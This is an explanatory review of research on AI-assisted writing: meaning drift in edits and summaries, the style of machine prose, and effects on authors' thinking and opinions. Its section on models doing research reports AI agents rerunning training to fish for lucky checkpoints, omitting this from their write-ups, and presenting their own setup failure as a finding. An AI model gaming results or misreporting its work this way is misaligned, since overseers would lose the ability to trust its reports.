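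## Whether a model's draft, edit or summary keeps the author's meaning

The NeurIPS chairs worried that a model's text could be polished and still depart from what its authors meant. People agree that this can happen but disagree about how often it does and whether authors notice.

### One sentence, edited

As an illustration, suppose the researcher with the quiz experiment writes this sentence:

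> The chatbot mentioned the hint on 200 of 500 quiz questions, and it may not have needed the hint for some of the others.

She asks a model to make it clearer and more engaging, and gets this back:

> Surprisingly, across 500 questions chosen for their diversity, language models usually conceal the biases that drive their answers.

| Her wording | The edit | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "Surprisingly" | The edit reports a reaction. She may have expected the result. |
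| "500 quiz questions" | "500 questions chosen for their diversity" | The edit invents a reason. She may have taken the first 500 in a dataset. |
| "the chatbot" | "language models" | A finding about one model becomes a claim about all of them. |
| "mentioned the hint 200 times" | "usually conceal" | A count from one test becomes a general habit, and leaving something out becomes hiding it. |
| "the hint" | "the biases" | Her hints were the right answers. "Biases" suggests that something led the chatbot astray. |
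| "may not have needed the hint" | "that drive their answers" | Her caveat becomes a claim that contradicts it. |

The edit is shorter and reads well. Even "usually" is defensible, since the chatbot left out the hint on 300 of the 500 questions. An author who skims the edit for errors could easily accept it.

Edits can also weaken a claim. If the model adds "in some cases" to an exact count, the author claims less than she found. LessWrong's moderators list rephrasings, added qualifiers and swapped vocabulary among the ways model edits change meaning. They think authors often miss these changes because people tend not to read typical machine prose closely.

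### Summaries that broaden the claim

The best-known evidence is about summaries. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They called a conclusion "generalized" if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They checked whether the summaries contained such conclusions more often than the originals.

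Most models' summaries did. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. These are the numbers for the summaries by the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
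| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period, and added a claim of safety that was not in the conclusion it summarized.

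Other cases counted as overgeneralizations are much milder. An abstract stated that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the broader claims were warranted, so the table doesn't show how many summaries were wrong. But someone who asks only for a summary should get the original's claims, which may be narrow for a reason.

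The instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models that received it. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summaries because it was the exception, with results that didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. The recommendation is weaker than it sounds because Claude 3.7 Sonnet still doubled the number of generalized conclusions from 20 to 40, close to ChatGPT-4.5's 41. Claude's increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064), and ChatGPT's narrowly met it (p = 0.047). Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 had a clearer effect, cutting the odds by 76%. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change that setting.

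People overgeneralize too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of the full articles with summaries experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion. But experts writing for other experts are a high standard, and a university press office might have done worse.

All ten models are now old, and no known study has repeated the test on current ones. Assuming that the problem has gone away would be risky, since most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a possible cause. It found that two leading models interpret unquantified statements differently from scientists, so they may read such statements more broadly than the writer intended. If so, the researcher can make her abstract harder to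 overgeneralize by writing "this chatbot mentioned" instead of "chatbots mention".

### Edits that move the conclusion

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep an author's meaning when they edit an existing draft. They used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had received an expert's feedback and revised the essay. The team gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from completing or expanding the essay to making minimal edits or fixing only the grammar.

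To compare the revisions, the team converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The models' revisions moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' revisions went in many different directions. Even when the team asked for minimal edits, the models' versions had 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns than the students' drafts.

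Embeddings reflect style as well as content, so a large shift doesn't prove that the argument changed, but in some essays it clearly did. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, reversed the claim, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, which no longer follows, but dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition about production costs.

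The test was a little unfair because the expert feedback covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to fix only the grammar had conflicting instructions. This could explain the added condition, but hardly the reversal. Without the feedback, the models changed the essays' emotional tone even more. A bigger limitation is that these models are small and cheap, and a researcher editing a paper would probably use a stronger one.

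Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked; 27 of those 55 used it heavily. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among these heavy users than in the group without a model.

The model may not have caused this. The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write. Heavy users felt their essays were less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone. An author's satisfaction with a draft is therefore doubtful evidence that it meets Neel Nanda's proposed standard of standing by a text as much as if you had written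 it yourself.

The other 28 people used the model lightly, for example to look things up or get advice, and 12 of them refused to let it generate any of the essay. Their essays resembled those of the group without a model, in their embeddings and in how the writers rated them. Of everything these experiments tested, this light use is closest to how Justis Mills works. He asks a model for criticism and then writes the words himself. None of the experiments tests an author who types in selected suggestions, or one who dictates a full draft and then edits the model's transcript.

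Abdulhai and colleagues studied experts' writing by comparing reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each paper had one review that a detector classed as human and one that it classed as fully machine-written. Scores in the machine-written reviews were a full point higher on average. These reviews focused less on a paper's clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce or scale up the work. If the reviewers had formed their own opinions and only wanted help expressing them, the model seems to have replaced some of those opinions with its own priorities. But a reviewer who has a model write the whole review may never have formed an opinion.

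### Errors that accumulate

A paper goes through many revisions, and a model that rewrites the whole file can change something each time. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, simulated repeated editing with 19 models and documents from 52 professional fields. They told a model to make a change and then, in a new session, to undo it. For example, it had to split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back into date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Each document went through ten such pairs, or 20 edits.

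The scoring didn't penalize harmless differences. In a recipe, the ingredients could come back in a different order, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowered the score a lot. This makes the scores better evidence of lost content than embeddings are.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

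These were the best three of the 19 models, and on average the 19 lost half of the content. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, so someone who rereads a few paragraphs after each edit may well miss them. Four of the models were also given tools to read and write files and run code, and their final scores were about six points lower on average with the tools than without them.

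A researcher who asks for a copyedit shouldn't expect to lose a quarter of her paper. Many of the test documents were structured files such as music notation or crystallography data, the tests involved reorganizing documents, which is harder than polishing them, and nobody corrected errors between edits. However, the models did worse on natural language than on program code. The researcher can avoid most of the accumulated errors by keeping her own version as the master copy and accepting changes into it one at a time.

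### When the model also did the research

If a model also ran the experiments, the text has to accurately report what the experiments found. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each on AI chips to invent a new training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that neither came close to a recent human method. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the results, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

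Both write-ups also described in detail methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods were based on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". So an author could check every sentence, find nothing false, and still publish a misleading paper.

Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including short research reports. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The equivalent mistake in the quiz experiment would be to count answers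 that the software had cut off as answers that left out the hint.

Newer models still fell short in November, when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Mantell and Stewart reported that models in the earlier round had fallen short on tasks that needed broader judgment, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results. These results are a reason not to publish unsupervised drafts. They apply much less to an author who follows Nanda's advice and settles on one to three claims before a model drafts anything, because she has already decided what her results show.

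### What checking can catch

The researcher would catch nearly every change in the quiz sentence by putting the two versions side by side and checking which model each claim covers, how many cases it covers, and how sure she is of it. After an edit, comparison software can highlight each changed word. A draft written from bullet points has no earlier version to compare, so she has to trace each sentence to a line in her notes or a number in her table. A 2,000-word post has about 100 sentences, so at half a minute each this takes 50 minutes, longer than the 40 minutes LessWrong's 2025 guide would have required for the whole post.

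She also has to go through her notes and check that each point is in the draft, because checking only the draft's sentences won't reveal a dropped caveat. Separately, she has to look up the references to catch fabricated citations, and read the cited papers to catch real ones cited for findings they don't contain.

Her notes may not record why she chose those 500 questions, in which case she has to remember the reason to see that "chosen for their diversity" is false. If an agent ran the experiment, she needs the full logs, because its notes may omit the same reruns as its write-up. Epoch AI's researchers learned from the transcripts that Fable and Sol knew the reruns would inflate their scores.

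Another model can compare the versions more quickly than the author can, but much less reliably. Laban and colleagues tested several general-purpose measures of whether two versions of a document matched, including asking GPT-5.4 to judge. None explained more than a quarter of the variation in their detailed content scores. A model may point the author to some altered sentences, but if it reports no changes, she still has to compare the versions herself.

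## Whether machine prose is worse to read

An edit can keep everything the author meant and still make the text tedious. Readers on the alignment forums complain that machine prose is generic and padded, even in posts whose ideas they like. *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere*, a 2026 complaint on LessWrong, mentions four posts on the site that year that sounded machine-written, and calls at least two of them valuable and sincere.

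### What readers complain about

Suppose the researcher with the quiz experiment writes, "The chatbot mentioned the hint on 200 of 500 questions." She asks a model to make this more engaging, and it might write:

> Hints don't just change answers. They reshape how a model reasons. And this is where it gets interesting. Across 500 questions, the chatbot mentioned the hint only 200 times, revealing a critical transparency gap and underscoring the importance of robust oversight.

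The new version takes 41 words to report the single finding that her sentence reported in 10. It opens with a stock contrast, denying something nobody had said in order to assert something grander. The third sentence only announces the next one. "Transparency gap" sounds like a technical term, but nobody has defined it. The ending would fit almost any paper on AI safety, which illustrates the complaint that different authors' posts start to sound as if one person wrote them. Over a whole post, models also tend to add unnecessary headings and bulleted lists.

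Another LessWrong user minds the low density more than the style, and resents having to skip entire paragraphs and ignore every fifth word. The user cited a passage from someone's essay. The essay's writer replied that part of it had gone through about ten drafts and a long exchange with Claude, and that they used models mainly to make their writing clearer and denser. So a writer can work hard to avoid padding and still leave some in.

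### Measuring the style

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of thousands of human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They gave the first passage to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four versions of Llama 3, all from 2024, and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. Then they compared the output with the second passage, using 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

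| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Reading the hint, the chatbot chose B" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That it left out the hint is notable" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "the omission of the hint" | 2.1 times |
| Paired words or phrases | "clear and robust" | 1.9 times |
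| Passive with no agent | "the hint was omitted" | About half |

GPT-4o also used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs. People use such words in fiction, but GPT-4o used them in many genres.

Reinhart and colleagues call this style "informationally dense", by which they mean that it packs a lot of nouns into each clause. Prose can be dense in this grammatical sense and still be padded, because the nouns may tell the reader very little, as in "underscoring the importance of robust oversight".

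Editing by a model pushes human drafts in a similar direction. Students revising their own essays typically changed the share of each part of speech by less than 5%, but the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested cut pronouns sharply even when asked for minimal edits. Fewer pronouns usually means fewer phrases like "I expected" and "we tried", which researchers use in their posts to explain how they came to believe something.

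These counts show that machine prose is different, but people have to judge whether it is worse. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop. Three professional copy-editors then marked those faults in news articles and short answers to search queries. The more faults they marked in a text, the more likely they were to call it slop. The best predictors were irrelevant material, low information density and an unsuitable tone, which matches the forum complaint well.

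The copy-editors largely agreed on which passages of the news articles had problems. Between any two editors, 64–80% of the marked passages overlapped. But they barely agreed on which texts were slop overall, with scores between −0.12 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also found faults in human-written articles. A reader who objects to a post will therefore be more convincing if they point to specific sentences than if they call the whole post slop.

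For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 trained creative writers edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They attributed 28% of their 8,035 edits to awkward wording, 20% to poor sentence structure, 18% to unnecessary exposition and 17% to clichés. The proportions were similar for all three models, so switching between them wouldn't have helped much. However, the paragraphs were fiction and personal essays, where readers expect more from the prose than they do in a methods section.

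### Why models write this way

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. At this stage it is called a base model. Developers then train it to follow instructions, partly by having people choose the better of two answers. They use those choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that score well.

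Raters who compare many answers quickly may favour whatever looks thorough. According to Shaib and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Anirudh Bharadwaj and others found that reward models give too much weight to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu add that a rater may have to choose between two answers with the same faults, in which case the model can't learn to avoid those faults from the rater's choice.

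Training can also turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose a polished answer over a plain one 60% of the time. In the usual mathematical model of such choices, the polished answer's score is higher by $r = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. In a common form of this training, the ideal result is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{r/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how closely the model has to stick to its original behaviour. If the base model wrote either version equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model will write the polished one about 58 times as often as the plain one. Real training is messier, but this shows how a model can end up with much less variety than the people who rated it would have wanted.

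The best evidence for this explanation comes from Llama 3, because Reinhart and colleagues could test it before and after instruction training. The base versions used most features at rates close to people's, and the trained versions didn't. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. This suggests that the difference comes from the later training rather than the original text. It doesn't show that the ratings cause it, since companies don't publish enough about the training to separate the effects of its parts.

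The problem seems to persist in newer models. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared two generations of models on news writing and found that the newer, instruction-trained ones had less varied grammar and, especially, vocabulary, while human news writing had hardly changed. The older models had no instruction training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training and age. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), models also reused stock phrases more than people did. For example, "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the machine texts and 870 times in the large human collection.

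If many authors use the same few models, their texts become more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that writing on online platforms became markedly less varied in complexity when ChatGPT came out, and that higher use of models predicted a further decline in variety. Something else that changed at the same time could have caused this, but in an experiment, having models polish human texts also narrowed the range of styles while mostly keeping the meaning. Content may also become more alike. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu cite experiments in which people using ChatGPT came up with more detailed ideas, but different people's ideas were more similar.

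### What readers choose when they don't know the source

People who complain about machine prose usually know or suspect that a model wrote it, which biases their judgement. Blind comparisons remove most of that bias, and their results are much more favourable to models.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) has the comparison closest to alignment writing. Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve paragraphs from 2022 papers on language technology, using prompts that colleagues and students said they used for their own writing. Twenty researchers in the field compared 200 pairs without being told which version was which. On a scale where 0 was neutral and 2 was a strong preference for one version, they favoured the machine's version for clarity (0.44), excitement (0.25) and, slightly, authenticity (0.12). They showed no clear preference on trustworthiness.

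The effects are small and come from a pilot study, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's edits always make research prose worse. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than any model a researcher would use now.

The study's design favoured the model in some ways. Miletić and Falk picked pairs that differed a lot and removed those with obvious machine artifacts. The rewrites often dropped references, which makes a paragraph smoother but less useful. Each reader saw only single paragraphs, so stock phrases had little chance to become annoying. The study didn't measure how readers react when the same phrases and contrasts recur within a post and across a week's reading.

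Who the readers are also matters. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked trained creative writers and three models from 2024 to write short passages in the style of famous authors. Readers then chose between a human and a machine passage without knowing which was which. Some readers were trained writers, and the rest were college-educated members of the public. In one condition the models got instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on an author's complete works.

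| Readers | Chose the prompted model for quality | Chose the fine-tuned model for quality |
|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | About 27% | 58% |
| 516 college-educated readers | About 57% | 70% |

The study reports the first column as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. In a choice between two texts, the odds ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the machine's text, so 0.13 means odds of 0.36 to 1, or about a 27% chance of choosing it.

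With ordinary prompting, the expert readers disliked the machine prose and the public slightly preferred it, though members of the public agreed with each other about the same pair only slightly more often than they would have by chance. LessWrong's regular readers see a lot of machine text and care about prose, so they are probably more like the experts. Clichés explained part of the experts' dislike, and the dislike disappeared after fine-tuning, which suggests that they objected to particular features of the models' prose that training can remove. However, the human writers were imitating someone else, so the test doesn't show how a model compares with a person writing in their own voice about their own work.

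Knowing the source probably also changes readers' judgments. The five raters Miletić and Falk interviewed afterwards were generally negative about machine writing, although the ratings as a whole favoured it. These raters had used clues such as bullet points and abbreviations to guess which texts were the machine's, with limited success. A direct test would give two groups the same post and tell only one of them that a model had helped write it. Neither of these studies did that, and no known blind test covers alignment posts or today's models.

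### Whether polish still signals quality

If readers can't rely on polish as evidence of careful thought, as Justis Mills argues, it should no longer predict how good a paper is. The reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found goes further, because model-assisted papers with more complex prose were less likely to be published. How much this shows depends on what they measured. They used the Flesch Reading Ease score,

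$$206.8 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}},$$

and reversed it so that a higher number meant more complex prose. In a single 25-word sentence, replacing "use" with "utilize" adds two syllables and raises the complexity by almost seven points. Long words and sentences may or may not come with complicated ideas. Kusumegi and colleagues got the same reversal with promotional language and with participial clauses, the feature that GPT-4o overused most.

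The study's conclusion, that complex machine language often disguises weak research, is one of three explanations. Reviewers may also recognize the style and mark down good research for it. Or complexity may show how much an author left to the model, since heavy editing probably either made the text plainer or led the detector to count the paper as unassisted. The study can't distinguish these explanations. It also judged quality by publication and followed preprints from 2023 only until June 2024. It does show that fancy prose had become a bad reason to expect a good paper, but not that using a model makes any particular paper worse.

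In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) tested whether reviewers had changed what they reward. Zheng counted the long words in the abstracts of 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025, excluding the field's own terms. Each paper had human reviews from its own year, and most also had reviews that a single AI system produced in early 2025. Since the AI applied the same standards to papers from every year, a change that appears in the human scores but not in the AI's suggests that the human reviewers had changed.

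In 2018–2020, an abstract near the top of the range for long words scored 0.075 standard deviations higher with human reviewers than a typical abstract. By 2023–2025, that advantage had fallen to 0.002. With the AI reviewer, the advantage fell from 0.109 to 0.094 over the same period. Zheng's explanation is that human reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary once it became easy to produce.

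The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because the human preference was already close to zero in 2020, recovered, and was close to zero again for ICLR 2023, whose papers were written before ChatGPT came out. Another possible explanation for the recent years is that long words now tend to come with weaker papers, and human reviewers notice the weakness while the AI reviewer misses it. Either way, authors gain nothing with human reviewers by sounding elaborate. Reviewers still slightly favoured abstracts that mixed long and short sentences, which became a little rarer after 2023.

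In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 69,209 health informatics papers. They found that model-assisted papers were cited about as often as others over the same period after publication, and appeared in journals with higher average impact factors. This is a reason not to treat model use itself as a bad sign. It doesn't contradict the findings of Kusumegi and colleagues, who included preprints that no journal had accepted. Model-assisted papers that pass peer review may do as well as others, even if a larger share of model-assisted submissions is weak.

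### What authors can repair

Asking a model to write differently helps less than one might expect. Reinhart and colleagues gave models 500 words of the author's own prose to imitate, but the models still used the grammar in the table above. *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere* says that even elaborate prompting hardly helps. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (November 2026), six models imitated individual reviewers, and each model's reviews still formed their own cluster when plotted by similarity. Samples seem to work better for Neel Nanda, who dictates the whole draft first. According to the LessWrong complaint, writing in one's first language and having a model translate, as Grunewald suggests, also avoids most of the style.

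Gwern describes more laborious methods in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025). One is to have a model write a style manual from your past writing, over several rounds. Another uses what Gwern calls anti-examples. You ask the model to improve a passage you like, which turns it into typical chatbot prose, and then give it the pair in reverse order, as an example of turning chatbot prose into yours. A third is to have the model generate many versions, rank them and keep the best. These are one writer's experiments, mostly with fiction, and Gwern gives no measurements.

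Better evidence supports fine-tuning. In the study of famous authors' styles, fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, but few researchers have several books' worth of prose to train on.

Models are also unreliable critics of this kind of prose. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the copy-editors' guide, and the models labelled 3–8% of texts as slop, while the copy-editors labelled about a third. When GPT-5 looked for one type of fault at a time in the news articles, it marked far more passages than the copy-editors had, and mostly different ones. Zheng's AI reviewer still rewarded long words. If the researcher asks a model which of her two drafts is better, it may well choose the more padded one.

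In Chakrabarty and colleagues' tests, expert readers most preferred paragraphs that a writer had edited, then ones that a model had edited using examples of the writers' edits, and lastly the unedited output. The writers mostly replaced text (74% of their edits) rather than deleting it (18%) or adding it (8%).

Cutting fixes most of the quiz passage. If the researcher deletes the first three sentences and everything after "200 times", she is left with "Across 500 questions, the chatbot mentioned the hint only 200 times." That is a decent sentence, but she still has to add the caveat that the chatbot may not have needed the hint on the other 300.

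## Whether handing over the writing weakens the thinking

An author can cut the padding from a model's draft, but cutting won't recover an idea she would have had while writing. People who worry that handing over the writing weakens the thinking often treat three separate claims as one: that the author misses errors and ideas in the current text, that her skill declines over months or years, and that the model shifts her opinions. Any of these could be true without the others. She might miss a flaw in one paper without losing any skill, or keep her skill while slowly adopting the model's views.

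### Errors and ideas that writing would have revealed

Suppose the researcher's notes say that the chatbot mentioned the hint on 125 of 250 maths questions but only 75 of 250 history questions. If she writes this up herself, she has to address the difference. She opens some transcripts and finds that the maths hints came before the question and the history hints after it, so the difference may have nothing to do with the subject. A model that has only her notes might write that the chatbot is "more transparent about quantitative reasoning". Because that sounds reasonable, she might never open the transcripts. John Hewitt requires a human first draft from his students partly for this reason.

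The best evidence that writing teaches the writer something comes from schools. *The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments with pupils in grades 1 to 12. Some pupils wrote about the material they were studying, while a comparison group had the same teaching time and content but wrote less or not at all. The pupils who wrote more scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on average, which places a typical pupil in that group above about 62% of the comparison group.

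Effects were smaller in the more rigorous experiments. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023), a summary of the meta-analysis, gives an effect of 0.21 for the 31 true experiments and 0.42 for the other 25. The effect was larger when the task prompted pupils to reflect on their own thinking (0.40, against 0.15 without such prompts) and when they analysed material instead of recording it (0.36 against 0.18). Graham and colleagues found that features like these didn't reliably explain why results differed between experiments, so these comparisons are only suggestive. Still, they fit the idea that pupils learn from the thinking a task requires rather than from producing sentences.

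These pupils were learning things their teachers already knew, and the comparison groups weren't editing a model's draft, which also takes some thought. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) describes a closer test, a randomized experiment in which 117 participants had help from ChatGPT, a human expert or checklists, or no help at all. The ChatGPT group got the highest essay scores but showed no matching gain in knowledge or in the ability to apply it elsewhere. So the quality of an essay was poor evidence of how much its author had learned. None of this research counted the errors that authors find or miss while writing, which matter most for a paper.

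### Skill that fades or never forms

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) recall an old argument about automation that if machines do the routine work and people handle only the exceptions, people get too little practice to handle the exceptions well. For an author, the exception might be a misleading sentence in an otherwise fine draft. To catch it, she has to be good at judging arguments, a skill she may have developed by writing her own.

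*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this, used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. For three sessions, 18 people used a language model, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. The model users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also had trouble quoting from essays they had finished minutes earlier. By the third session, they were mostly copying and pasting.

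Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used a model wrote unaided on a topic they had already written about. Their brain connectivity was lower than the unaided group's peak, and Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that they had built up a "cognitive debt". But it was higher than the unaided group's in the first session, and teachers gave their essays good scores, so the gap looks more like missed practice than lost ability.

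The study may not support even this reading. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that it needed about 159 participants. They object that the study's team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without making clear how it corrected for chance findings, and that it reported one result about quoting in the fourth session in two contradictory ways. Weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thinking, and people can quote a sentence without understanding it. The study's team also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but didn't report the answers.

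Surveys can't show a decline either. Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of using AI at work from 319 knowledge workers. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. But the workers were judging their own thinking on particular tasks, and Lee and colleagues didn't test whether that thinking had got worse over time. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* also cites a study by Gerlich of 666 British adults, in which AI use and critical-thinking performance were strongly negatively correlated (r = −0.68), but this may be because people who are weaker at critical thinking use AI more.

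Randomized experiments avoid that problem, though the best one tested programming rather than writing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half of them could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write all the code. The assisted group didn't finish significantly faster, and on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, they scored 4.15 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because the unassisted programmers had run into more errors and had to fix them.

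The scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
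| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more capable programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had. Part of the effect may not apply to writing, because a bad argument doesn't produce an error message.

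*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in experiments with 1,222 people on fractions and reading comprehension. In the better controlled of the two fractions experiments, 585 people practised with or without GPT-5 and then solved three problems alone. Those who had practised with GPT-5 got 71% right, compared with 77% for the others. People who had mostly asked GPT-5 for answers got 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications got 76%, although the two groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short for a skill to fade. People who got answers had practised less and were quicker to give up.

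Shen and Tamkin cite a writing experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved texts such as emails and performance reviews, but the improvement didn't carry over to tasks people then did alone. So using the model hadn't made people better at working alone, but this doesn't show that it had made them worse.

One author on the EA Forum says that some experienced fellow researchers' unaided drafts read much worse than they did a year earlier, and that they now turn to a chatbot when someone asks them a question in person. This is one person's observation, and the post, which argues against using models for core writing, includes no drafts to compare. The researchers may also put less care into a draft if they expect a model to rewrite it. Apart from this account, there is hardly any evidence about whether established researchers lose skill.

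### Opinions that drift

The evidence that models can shift opinions is stronger. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, which the team had secretly instructed to argue either that it is good or that it is bad.

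People whose assistant favoured one side were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for that side in their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, which suggests that they weren't only going along with the assistant to finish quickly. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions weren't balanced.

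*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments, with 2,582 people, that confirmed the effect on topics such as the death penalty and standardized testing. Participants moved almost half a point on a five-point scale towards the assistant's position, even if they accepted none of its suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The paper also reports that the suggestions had more influence during writing than when people just read them as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

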